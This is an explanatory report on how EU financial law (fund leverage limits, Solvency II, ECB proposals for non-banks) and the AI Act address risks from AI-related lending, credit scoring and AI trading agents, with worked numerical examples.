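Most investment funds sold to ordinary savers in the EU follow the UCITS Directive. A UCITS fund can borrow only temporarily and only up to 10% of its assets. It can normally put no more than 10% of its assets into one company's securities, or 20% if it tracks an index, with a higher ceiling in exceptional market conditions. As with the limit for banks, these ceilings apply to each company separately, so a fund that tracks a US technology index can consist almost entirely of AI-related shares. Such a fund has little debt, but heavy withdrawals can still force it to sell shares.

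Hedge funds and private credit funds come under the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD), which has no general cap on leverage. Managers choose their own limits and report to national authorities, which can impose a cap when a fund's borrowing threatens financial stability. In 2022 Ireland used this power to limit the debt of Irish property funds to 60% of their assets. An authority could also cap borrowing by funds that lend to AI companies, but it would first have to identify those funds and show that their borrowing threatened financial stability.

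An amendment that EU countries had to apply from 16 April 2026 sets stricter rules for funds that make loans. It limits a fund's total exposure to 175% of net assets if the fund is open-ended, meaning investors can withdraw money during its life, and to 300% if it is closed-ended, meaning they can't. With €100 million from investors, an open-ended fund that only makes loans can borrow another €75 million, and a closed-ended one can borrow €200 million. A lending fund must be closed-ended unless its manager can show that the fund could handle withdrawals. A fund that sells a loan normally has to keep 5% of it, which discourages careless lending.

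These are real limits on borrowing to finance AI, but they have several gaps:

- The leverage limits apply when lending is a fund's main strategy or when the loans it has made amount to at least half of its net assets. A fund that mainly buys loans made by others can fall outside them.
- A fund may lend no more than 20% of its capital to one borrower, but only when the borrower is a financial company or another fund. It can lend everything it has to a single data centre.
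- Funds set up before 15 April 2024 have until April 2029 to comply, although a fund already over the leverage limit can't increase its leverage in the meantime.
- A US manager that raises money from professional investors in the EU has to report to European authorities but does not have to respect the leverage limits.

In May the ECB asked supervisors to find out how many private credit funds fall outside the leverage limits because they do not meet the definition of a lending fund, and to act where such funds create systemic risk. Which funds the limits cover may therefore matter as much as how strict the limits are.

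The amendment also requires managers of most open-ended funds to choose at least two tools for slowing withdrawals, such as notice periods and gates (limits on how much investors can take out at one time). In early 2026, investors in US private credit funds with large exposures to software and AI asked for so much money back that their requests often reached the gates' limits. Gates help a fund avoid selling loans at very low prices, but investors who need cash may sell other assets instead. The ECB therefore wanted funds with hard-to-sell assets to set longer notice periods and allow withdrawals less often, so that they would rely less on gates. It also suggested that the EU may have to reconsider recent rule changes that let such funds be open-ended.

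### Insurers and pension funds

Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, does not cap how much an insurer can invest in AI. It requires insurers to invest prudently and to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Under its standard formula, a corporate bond with a duration of about five years requires capital worth 5.5% of its value if it is rated AA, and 15% if it is unrated. Longer bonds require more. Insurers therefore have a good reason to prefer a hyperscaler's bond to a loan to an unrated data-centre company. The formula does not account for whether both depend on the same demand for AI, and it adds a charge for large holdings in one company or group but not in one industry.

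For shares listed in developed countries, the basic charge is 39%, less than the 45% fall in US shares that the Bank of England assumed in its AI scenario. An adjustment raises the charge by up to ten percentage points after shares have done well and lowers it by up to ten after they have fallen, so that insurers don't all have to sell in a crash. After a long boom, the adjusted charge could well cover a 45% fall.

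Solvency II also gives insurers a reason to ask what private funds own. An insurer that invests in a credit fund has to calculate its capital requirement from the fund's individual assets. If it can't find out what those assets are, it generally has to treat its stake as a riskier kind of share, with a basic capital charge of 49%.

From 30 January 2027, a revised directive is due to give insurance supervisors more power over liquidity, including the ability, in exceptional circumstances, to temporarily stop customers from cashing in their policies. It also makes it easier for insurers to hold some long-term share investments at a capital charge of only 22%. Workplace pension funds follow a separate directive that leaves most capital requirements to national law, although ECB researchers listed these funds alongside insurers among the investors most exposed to private credit.

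### One loan, from a bank to a data centre

An invented example shows how the rules fit together. A euro area bank lends €100 million to a closed-ended private credit fund in Luxembourg. Insurers and pension funds have put another €100 million into the fund, which lends the whole €200 million to a company building a data centre in Texas. The company's owner adds the remaining €50 million of the data centre's €250 million cost. A hyperscaler signs a lease for the data centre.

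Suppose the tenant later leaves and the company has to sell the building and its chips. The table shows how the proceeds would be divided, in millions of euros, ignoring interest and earlier repayments.

| Sale price | Bank gets | Fund's investors get | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

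The bank loses nothing until the data centre has lost 60% of its value, and by then the insurers and pension funds have lost everything they put in. The ECB's scenario follows the same pattern. Banks may be too comfortable with such loans, because chips becoming obsolete could cause most of that 60% fall.

The loan also complies with the main rules. It is far below the limit of 25% of a large bank's capital, and the fund's exposure is 200% of its net assets, within the 300% limit for closed-ended funds. An open-ended fund with the same balance sheet would exceed its limit of 175%. The limits exclude anything the owner borrowed to raise its €50 million and what the insurers owe.

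| Who | What they can see | What they can limit |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | The reports that the loan contract requires from the fund | The size and terms of its loan |
| The ECB | The bank's loan to the fund, and other euro area banks' loans to it | The bank's capital and, if needed, its exposure |
| Luxembourg's fund supervisor | The fund's borrowing and main investments | The fund's leverage |
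| The insurers' supervisors | Each insurer's stake and the capital it holds | The capital, and imprudent investments |
| No EU authority as a matter of course | The Texas company's other debts and the details of its lease | Nothing |

No authority in Europe is certain to see the whole chain of financing, because that would require combining reports from banking, fund and insurance supervisors in several countries with contracts signed in the United States. The ECB said in May that banks' direct lending to private market funds was marginal, but that several layers of leverage made the risk hard to assess. Its researchers also noted that there was still no common international definition of private credit, so two supervisors can count different loans as private credit.

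A bank might also lend to a company directly and again through a fund without noticing that both loans depend on the same business. The ECB cited data suggesting that close to a third of euro area companies with leveraged loans had also received private credit at some point between 1990 and 2025.

If the fund and its manager were in Delaware instead of Luxembourg, the 300% limit would not apply, and European supervisors would know less about the fund. The bank's loan would still count toward the bank's own limit, and the fund's euro area investors could still lose all their money.

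### What the ECB wants for non-banks

According to an ECB blog post of November 2024, existing rules for non-banks mainly protect investors and the integrity of markets. A fund can satisfy such rules by informing its investors accurately, spreading its money across many companies and paying withdrawals on time. It can still add to a wider fall in prices if hundreds of other compliant funds are selling the same bonds, and only macroprudential rules would address that. According to the post, such rules should not simply copy the ones for banks, because non-banks are too varied.

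This gap is older than the AI boom in debt markets, and officials had been fairly open about it. In December 2025, Lagarde, as chair of the ESRB, told the European Parliament that authorities have to monitor the system as a whole because risks cross borders and sectors (Debrecen Sun, *ESRB Chair Christine Lagarde emphasizes system-wide financial stability and regulatory vigilance*, 2025). Her Sintra remark about the oversight of non-banks was part of this longer effort.

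In October 2025, the IMF's *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* reported that many non-banks worldwide disclose little about their assets, leverage and liquidity. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia had begun to test banks and non-banks together, and the IMF thought their work showed a need for better data, closer coordination and "regulatory innovation to keep pace".

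In its May review, the ECB responded to these concerns by asking authorities to share data across borders and test the whole financial system at once, which would show whether one firm's efforts to save itself would hurt others. It asked for stronger EU powers to deal with leverage at non-banks and with funds that promise quick withdrawals but hold assets they can't sell quickly. It also proposed a separate legal category for private credit funds, which would at least make them easier to count. By autumn the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets had named private credit a key vulnerability, according to the EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026).

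Vujčić set out more specific measures in an online speech to a finance conference in Frankfurt on 16 November, and the ECB published it as *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). According to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), he said AI and sovereign debt stood out as risks compared with a year earlier. To make forced sales less likely, he wanted investment funds to match their withdrawal terms to how easily they can sell their assets. He also wanted money market funds, where companies and investors keep cash, to hold larger reserves that they can use in a crisis.

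For hedge funds, he suggested considering leverage limits, minimum margins or minimum haircuts. A haircut is the gap between the value of the securities a fund pledges and the amount it can borrow against them. With a 1% haircut, a fund needs €1 million of its own money to hold €100 million of bonds, and a 1% fall in their price wipes that money out. With a 5% haircut, it needs €5 million, and the price would have to fall 5% to wipe that out.

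A minimum haircut could also reach funds that a leverage limit does not cover. An EU leverage limit applies to funds whose managers the EU supervises, but a haircut rule could apply to every loan that a euro area bank makes against securities, including one to a hedge fund in New York. The ECB asked in May for a combination of the two approaches. A New York fund could still borrow from a US bank on easier terms.

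Two days after the speech, the November review repeated that the rules for non-banks needed a macroprudential approach to protect market liquidity under stress. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reported the review's finding that protections against system-wide risk were less developed for non-banks than for banks. These measures would reduce the damage if investors rushed to sell AI shares and bonds, and would help just as much if the selling started elsewhere, but none would cap AI borrowing.

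### The case for more market finance

By contrast, Vujčić's "key message" was that "Europe needs more market-based finance", and he said safeguards had to accompany its growth. European policymakers think too little investment in risky new businesses is one of the main reasons Europe has failed to develop new technology on the scale of the United States and China. A bank is poorly placed to fund a start-up with no collateral and no profits, because it earns only interest even if the company succeeds. A fund that owns shares in twenty start-ups can lose money on most of them and still profit overall if one does very well.

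The EU is therefore trying to expand the sector that the ECB wants to regulate more closely. Eurofi's *Enhancing the NBFI resilience* (2025), a collection of views on non-bank rules, includes the argument that a successful capital markets union will make non-banks larger and tie them more closely to banks. These ties can be useful because they let banks pass risks to investors better able to bear them. Cera and colleagues also thought private credit could bring long-term money to innovative companies.

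Heavier duties could slow this down. A lower leverage limit reduces what a fund can lend, and a long notice period deters savers who may need their money. Strict EU rules could also send investors to US managers outside the leverage limits, leaving Europeans with much the same risk and their supervisors with less information. The low exposures and losses in the ECB's work support this argument. So does a February report by the ECB and the ESRB, which found that links between banks and non-banks were significant but did not pose "acute" risks at the time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU banks face hidden risks from non-bank funding ties, report warns*.

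This evidence is a stronger argument against new limits on private credit than against better reporting, because the estimates of low exposure depend on data that the ECB considers incomplete. It is also less reassuring about hedge funds, whose leverage can force them to sell within days. A larger non-bank sector would not necessarily help European start-ups, because euro area non-banks have been putting much of the money they already have into US shares.

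In its May review, the ECB also said there was room to remove undue complexity from bank regulation, provided that banks stayed as resilient. It wanted deeper equity markets and more integrated supervision, and the EU has made some progress on supervision. A package on market integration and supervision would give EU-level authorities a larger role. SAFE (2026), a financial research institute in Frankfurt, reported in October that the Council had agreed its position on the package. The Council still has to settle the final text with the Parliament.

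## What the AI Act covers in finance and what it leaves out

The AI Act regulates AI as a product that one company makes and another uses, much as EU law regulates machinery. Only two of the high-risk uses it lists are specific to finance: judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and assessing risks and setting prices for their life and health insurance. The main duties for both are due to apply from December 2027. The Act doesn't cover AI companies' debts or share prices, and it has little effect on trading. Of the dangers that officials described in Sintra, it addresses cyberattacks most directly, through duties for the developers of the most powerful models.

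### How the Act works

A provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer. Providers outside the EU also have to comply if they sell their systems there or if people in the EU use the output. A company's obligations depend mostly on what the system is for.

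The Act bans a few uses of AI. For example, a lender may not use it to exploit people's financial distress in a way likely to cause them significant harm.

High-risk uses are legal but carry the heaviest duties. The provider has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. The deployer has to assign competent staff to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. Breaches can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

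Some transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. For instance, a bank's chatbot must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must document their models and give information about them to companies that build products on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also look for serious risks and reduce them.

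The Act imposes almost no duties on most other uses of AI. It used to require companies to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and companies now only have to take measures that support that understanding.

### Loans and insurance for individuals

High-risk uses fall into eight areas, including policing and education. The two financial uses belong to the area of essential services, but banks can also come under other areas, for instance when they use AI to choose between job applicants. Both financial uses concern "natural persons", the legal term for individuals as opposed to companies. Car and home insurance are not listed as high-risk uses.

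In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it interprets the list. They are not binding, and a consultation on them ran until 23 July. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the draft counts bank accounts, mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans such as leisure loans. A system that scores mortgage applicants would therefore be high-risk, but one used only for holiday loans might not be.

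A bank can't avoid the duties by having an employee approve each decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. The Act exempts systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, which might include sorting scanned payslips. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them. Credit scoring nearly always involves profiling, so few scoring systems will qualify.

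General assistants are harder to classify because their users decide what to do with them. Under the draft, a provider that markets an assistant as suitable for almost any purpose is presumed to intend it for high-risk uses, unless it clearly excludes them in all its materials. As DLA Piper pointed out, a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

AI that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit-scoring category only if that is its main purpose. The exemption does not cover money-laundering checks, but these usually fall outside the category anyway because they don't assess whether someone can repay a loan. Systems that calculate how much capital a bank needs are also normally outside it, unless the bank uses the same system to score its customers.

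### Uses outside the list

From December 2027, the AI Act will generally classify AI systems that decide whether someone gets a loan, however small, as high-risk. Its high-risk list leaves out systems that manage portfolios of any size, trading systems, and AI that helps to run payment systems or clearing houses, although the EU has separate rules for algorithmic trading. The list covers safety components of critical infrastructure only for digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

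The Act does not cover AI companies' debt because its duties apply to AI systems and models, not to bonds. A developer could comply with every article and still go bankrupt, losing its lenders' money. The Act therefore does not address Adrian's main worry in Sintra.

The AI Act also provides no way to count how many firms rely on the same model. Suppose thirty banks buy the same scoring system, and each documents and oversees it properly. If the system underestimates the risk of lending to people who work in construction, all thirty banks make the same mistake, and their losses arrive in the same recession. Lagarde raised a related concern in Frankfurt at the end of September, warning that firms using similar models could react in the same way, according to The Brussels Times.

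The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. Trading fits none of the areas, and a threat to financial stability is not one of the criteria. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make AI trading high-risk.

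### Who enforces it, and the ECB's role

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. For a bank or insurer, this is normally its existing financial supervisor, though a country may choose another authority if the two coordinate. The Act also spares financial firms some duplicate duties. For example, if a bank follows the internal governance rules in financial law, the Act treats it as having met the duty to monitor its high-risk systems.

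The ECB does not enforce the Act, but national authorities have to tell it what they discover about a bank's AI if it could matter for banking supervision. The ECB gave the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* on its own initiative while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the amendments. In it, the ECB said it wanted an explicit legal basis for passing information to those authorities too. Without one, it could find during an inspection that a bank governed its scoring system badly and be unsure whether it could tell the authority that enforces the Act.

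The ECB was also concerned that banks could get conflicting instructions from it and from market surveillance authorities. The internal models that large banks use to calculate capital requirements are not high-risk under the Act. But banking law requires these models to play an essential role in approving loans, which ties them closely to the scoring models that are high-risk. The ECB might approve a variable because it predicts defaults well, and a market surveillance authority might later object because the variable puts some group of applicants at a disadvantage. The ECB acknowledged that better information sharing would not completely solve this.

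Soon after the EU agreed on the AI Act, Risk.net's *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* reported that policy insiders already feared the new AI regulators and existing supervisors would fight over jurisdiction.

Lagarde signed the opinion less than four months before the Sintra forum, so it is better evidence of the ECB's view of the Act than the headlines that followed the forum. The ECB welcomed the aim of simplifying the Act and asked for some simple statistical models to be taken off the high-risk list. It did not ask for the Act to cover trading, shared models or any other threat to financial stability.

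### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because a model reaches so many users or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread widely. In finance, systemic risk doesn't need to involve a capable model or any other technology.

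The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

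By the same rule, training a bank's scoring model with a million parameters on 10 million past loans, with a hundred passes through the data, takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than a billionth of the threshold. The threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it would be irrelevant even if the bank trained its model for much longer. Yet if every large bank bought the same small model, its errors could greatly affect financial stability.

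The two meanings overlap somewhat. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it considers the number of business users when deciding. The Act's preamble also mentions disruptions of critical sectors and harm to "public and economic security". A model that could break into banks' computers on a large scale would be a systemic risk in both senses. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, help in making weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, which could include a financial one.

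Herding is much harder to fit into the Act's definition of systemic risk. If 200 asset managers use agents built on the same powerful model, one piece of bad news could lead all the agents to sell the same bonds. This risk is hardly specific to the model's capabilities, because it arises from the managers all choosing the same model, and an older, weaker model could have caused the same sales. A lawyer could still argue that the risk meets the definition because of the model's reach.

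Even if the Commission accepted the argument, it could impose duties only on the developer, who doesn't know what the funds own or how much they have borrowed. The developer could perhaps test whether its agents all react alike, but it could not make the funds hold more cash. The Act's concept of systemic risk could therefore cover a dangerous ability in a model that banks depend on, and in rare cases perhaps herding, but not a wave of defaults on data-centre loans.

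### A consumer loan and a company loan

The Act comes closest to ordinary banking in its coverage of lending. In a hypothetical case, a nurse applies to a bank for €15,000 to renovate her kitchen, and a furniture company applies for €1.5 million to buy machines. The bank uses similar AI systems to assess both applications and rejects both.

| Rules | Nurse's loan | Furniture company's loan |
|---|---|---|
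| AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 | No high-risk duties |
| Consumer credit law | Explanation and human review on request | Does not apply |
| Data protection law | Limits on fully automated decisions | Does not protect company data |
| EU guidelines on bank lending | Apply | Apply |
| Rules for banks' capital models | Apply if the bank uses its own models | Apply if the bank uses its own models |

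The nurse has considerable protection even before the high-risk duties start. Under a revised consumer credit directive that EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, she can ask a person at the bank to explain the automated assessment and review the decision. The bank may not use data from social networks to assess her. Data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable account of how her data had been used. A complex formula was not enough, the court held.

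Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, unless other EU law already provides one. The bank will also have to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

The furniture company has none of these rights. The European Commission gave a nearly identical case, a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets and financial statements, as an example of what is not high-risk. The draft also excludes credit checks on an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Sole traders count as natural persons, but a system that scores a sole trader's business from business data alone would still not be high-risk. A self-employed plumber's protection could therefore depend on whether the bank looks only at his business accounts or also at his private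 ones.

Banking law treats loans to people and loans to companies much more alike than the AI Act does. Under European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines, banks that use automated models for either kind of lending should understand and document them. Banks also estimate each company borrower's probability of default over the next year. *Headwind or tailwind?*, an ECB working paper (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026), explains that this estimate influences credit limits, pricing and provisions for losses. If a bank uses its own models, the estimate also affects its capital requirement.

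The paper shows that a change in banks' estimates of default risk can affect companies' access to credit. After the release of ChatGPT, banks in four large euro area economies lowered these estimates by about 5%, for example from 2% to 1.9%, for companies in industries highly exposed to AI. Within each market, they judged leading companies less favourably relative to competitors. The leaders then received relatively less credit, lost more of their existing bank relationships and found fewer new lenders. The changed rankings also helped to predict which companies later ran into trouble. The paper did not study loans made by AI, but if an AI system had made such estimates and got them wrong, a company that lost its credit line would have had no claim under the AI Act.

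Dividing loans this way makes sense if the aim is to protect individuals, who are less able than companies to challenge a bank or do without its services. It is a strange division for financial stability, because the furniture company's default would cost a bank about as much as a hundred defaults like the nurse's.

### Lending in a downturn

Adrian thought the central question for supervisors was how AI lending systems would perform when defaults rise and borrowers behave differently. A model can be very accurate for years and then fail in those conditions. For example, it may learn that people who have recently changed jobs are good borrowers, because in a strong economy most of them have moved to better-paid work. In a recession, employers often dismiss their newest staff first, so a recent job change becomes a sign of higher risk.

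Suppose a bank uses such a model to approve 10,000 loans of €15,000, a total of €150 million. It expects 2% of the borrowers to default within a year and to lose half of what it lent them, or €1.5 million. Before those losses, the bank earns €4.5 million from the loans after its other costs. If 8% default instead, the defaults cost €6 million and the portfolio loses €1.5 million. The bank may then stop lending to everyone who resembles the defaulters. If its competitors use the same model, those people can't borrow anywhere, and their lower spending makes the recession worse.

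According to the EBA's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence, most EU banks have used technologies such as AI and big data analytics for at least five years. But banks' problem loans were at a record low in September 2026, so recent data give newer models relatively few defaults to learn from.

Banking law deals with this problem more directly than the AI Act. A bank that uses its own models to calculate capital must base its default estimates on long-run averages, allow for larger losses in a downturn and run stress tests. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't require a lender to be able to survive a recession. However, the Act will apply to consumer lenders without a banking licence, which bank capital rules may not cover.

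Neither law fully addresses Adrian's question, because both mainly require checks on each lender's model separately. Thirty banks can each hold enough capital to withstand a recession and still deepen it by refusing to lend to the same customers.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

Adrian's other concern was that supervisors may not be able to assess a lending decision if they can't understand the reasons for it. In older statistical models, the reasons are easy to see. In an invented logistic regression, one of the standard methods for credit scoring, the probability of default *p* depends on two facts about the applicant:

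log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −4 + 3 × (share of income spent on debt) + 1 × (missed a payment in the past year)

If the nurse spends 40% of her income on debt and has missed no payments, the right-hand side is −2.8, so her probability of default is about 6%. With a missed payment it is −1.8, and the probability rises to about 14%. The bank can tell her exactly how much the missed payment counted, and a supervisor can check whether the weight is reasonable.

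For this reason the ECB asked that the high-risk category expressly exclude logistic regression and similar models when banks use them on their own for credit scoring. It argued that these models are not the "black boxes" that justify the Act's stricter duties, and that banking supervisors already examine them closely. The ECB seems right that the models can be explained, but a simple model can still discriminate if it learns from biased data. In June, DLA Piper found that financial firms still had trouble working out which of their existing models counted as AI systems at all.

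A large neural network has no short list of weights like this. It may combine hundreds of facts, and a missed payment may count heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another. A bank can change one fact at a time and see how the score changes, but the result holds only for that applicant. Generative AI adds another difficulty because it can give different answers to the same question. An article on the UK in Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) acknowledged that AI's outcomes "cannot always be fully explained in real time".

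Adrian thought supervisors needed to know enough about a bank's AI system to judge whether the bank governs and controls it well, and whether it is fair and would hold up under stress, but not every technical detail. They can find out part of this without explaining any single decision, for example by giving the system data from past recessions and seeing whom it would have approved. Such tests are more useful for financial stability than the AI Act's right to an explanation. A loan applicant may learn that a missed payment counted against her, but a supervisor could not work out from such explanations, however many there were, how the bank's lending would change if unemployment doubled.

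Both approaches become harder if AI agents take over more of the process. Most generative AI in lending still helps loan officers gather and interpret information, so a person remains responsible, at least formally. Adrian warned that the usual principles of accountability might be difficult to apply to systems that change how they reach decisions while in use.

### The postponed duties

The AI Act's high-risk duties for lending and insurance were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reported that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

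| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions, on AI-made sexual images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including credit scoring and life and health insurance |
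| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The delay was mostly for practical reasons. The technical standards for companies to follow were late, and so were many of the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The European Parliament and Council concluded that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and said the changes should not reduce the level of protection.

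Banks welcomed the extra time, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, published by Risk.net in June. They still had to prepare their chatbots for August because the amendment did not change that deadline. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* noted that the Commission had published guidelines to help companies meet the transparency duties.

Sixteen months is a long delay given the pace of progress Breeden described in Sintra. Scoring systems already in use by December 2027 will also be exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, so banks have some reason to introduce new systems before the deadline.

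The delay, though, changes very little for the risks discussed in Sintra. Bringing the high-risk duties forward would have protected individual borrowers sooner, but it would not have reduced the hyperscalers' debts or stopped two hundred funds from using the same model.

### What financial law has to do instead

The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights across the whole economy, not financial stability, so it would be unfair to call these gaps a failure. The EU already had detailed laws for banks, insurers, funds and markets, which usually apply whatever technology a firm uses. For example, a bank needs capital against bad loans whether AI or its staff approved them.

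The EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. This assessment is more optimistic than the ECB's opinion a few months later, but it mainly addresses concerns about conflicting duties, and laws that don't conflict can still miss the same risk.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examined the gaps more thoroughly in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee. They concluded that the AI Act focuses on risks to individuals and is therefore insufficient against most sources of systemic risk. They still considered it useful because limiting the riskiest uses of AI could indirectly reduce firms' dependence on the same systems and make people less inclined to trust AI too much. The report gives their own views and is not an official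 ESRB warning.

The paper traces AI's risks to three market failures. Building advanced models is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, which leaves banks with few alternatives if a provider fails or raises its prices. Developers also know far more about their models than the banks that use them or the banks' supervisors. Because people have limited time and knowledge, they tend to accept answers that look plausible, especially after a model has performed well for a while.

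The authors thought, with some reservations, that existing tools could cope. They thought supervisors could adjust capital and liquidity requirements to account for faster withdrawals and more frequent cyberattacks. Supervisors could also demand extra capital from banks that used AI carelessly, as the ECB already can. For markets, they suggested wider use of circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far too fast, and a review of insider trading rules.

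Some of Cecchetti and colleagues' newer ideas look less convincing. They suggested labels that state when and how a financial product uses AI. A label could help a saver choose a fund, but it would not show how many other funds rely on the same model. They also proposed giving AI providers "skin in the game", a financial stake in the results like the one investors expect hedge fund managers to have. This could make providers more careful. But Cecchetti and colleagues note that the EU's macroprudential authorities cannot regulate AI providers, most of which are outside the EU, and that the law would first have to settle who is responsible when AI causes harm.

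They are less confident that existing tools can deal with the concentration of AI providers, the use of similar models and more cyberattacks, which may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". These are some of the main ways AI could make a financial crisis worse. They also worry that acting too early could slow useful innovation, so they recommend phasing in new rules. Their most urgent advice is for supervisors to acquire enough skilled staff and computing power, since an authority with conventional tools would be "blind to emerging risks".

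The ECB has moved in a similar direction. In May 2024, Leitner, Singh and colleagues wrote in *The rise of artificial intelligence* only that targeted initiatives might be needed if the existing framework could not deal with a problem. By 18 November 2026, when the ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, its researchers had more specific requests. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that institutions could share risks even when they used AI for different tasks, because they relied on the same few model and cloud providers. It also found that they could be exposed through borrowers whose businesses AI was changing.

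The study called for better data on the use of AI, stronger oversight of critical providers, and changes to market safeguards and supervisors' capabilities. An existing EU law, DORA, provides part of that provider oversight by covering financial firms' critical technology suppliers. Better data may have to come first, because a supervisor can't tell that thirty banks depend on the same model until those banks report which models they use.

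## Trading by AI agents and the EU's market safeguards

Supervisors also know little about AI in trading. In his paper for the Sintra panel, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) noted that researchers have no data on which market participants rely on which algorithms. Most evidence on how AI traders would affect a market therefore comes from simulations.

AI trading could do harm in three main ways. Agents may react alike to the same news and all sell together, algorithms may learn to coordinate prices without being told to, and fast automated trading may spread to markets with few buyers and sellers. EU law already makes trading firms test their algorithms, makes exchanges halt trading when prices swing sharply, and bans market manipulation. These rules work best against a single faulty algorithm or dishonest trader, and are much weaker when many algorithms each work as intended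 but cause damage together.

### How much AI agents trade

Computers have done most share trading for years. An article in the ECB's research bulletin, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), puts machine-learning algorithms' share of equity trading at 60–70% in the United States and other major markets. But most of this software follows fairly narrow strategies at high speed, and very little of it chooses what to pursue.

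Agents that do so still seem rare. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this "could change quickly". Five months later, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but it fits what Breeden said.

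According to the latest figure, nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area use generative AI. This is weak evidence of how much they use it for trading, because a bank that uses AI to summarise documents counts the same as one that lets it buy bonds.

Some banks are testing more ambitious uses. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reported that eight of JPMorgan's agents outperformed both a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. Such simulations use past prices, which the agents' trades cannot affect. If hundreds of funds used these agents, their trades would move prices, and the historical results would be a poor guide to how the agents would perform.

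### Agents that sell together

When agents built on similar models sell on the same bad news, the price may fall far enough to reach other agents' loss limits, which makes them sell too. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a research survey, describes such "correlated exits" as a plausible cause of flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes.

If agents made unrelated mistakes, one agent's needless sale would often meet another's needless purchase. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, expressed this with a standard formula. For *N* agents whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

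variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same. To measure the second term, the researchers gave seven language models 64 invented market scenarios and looked at the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for any number of models. If this part of their trading had been unrelated across models, the variance for a hundred models would have been about 0.0002.

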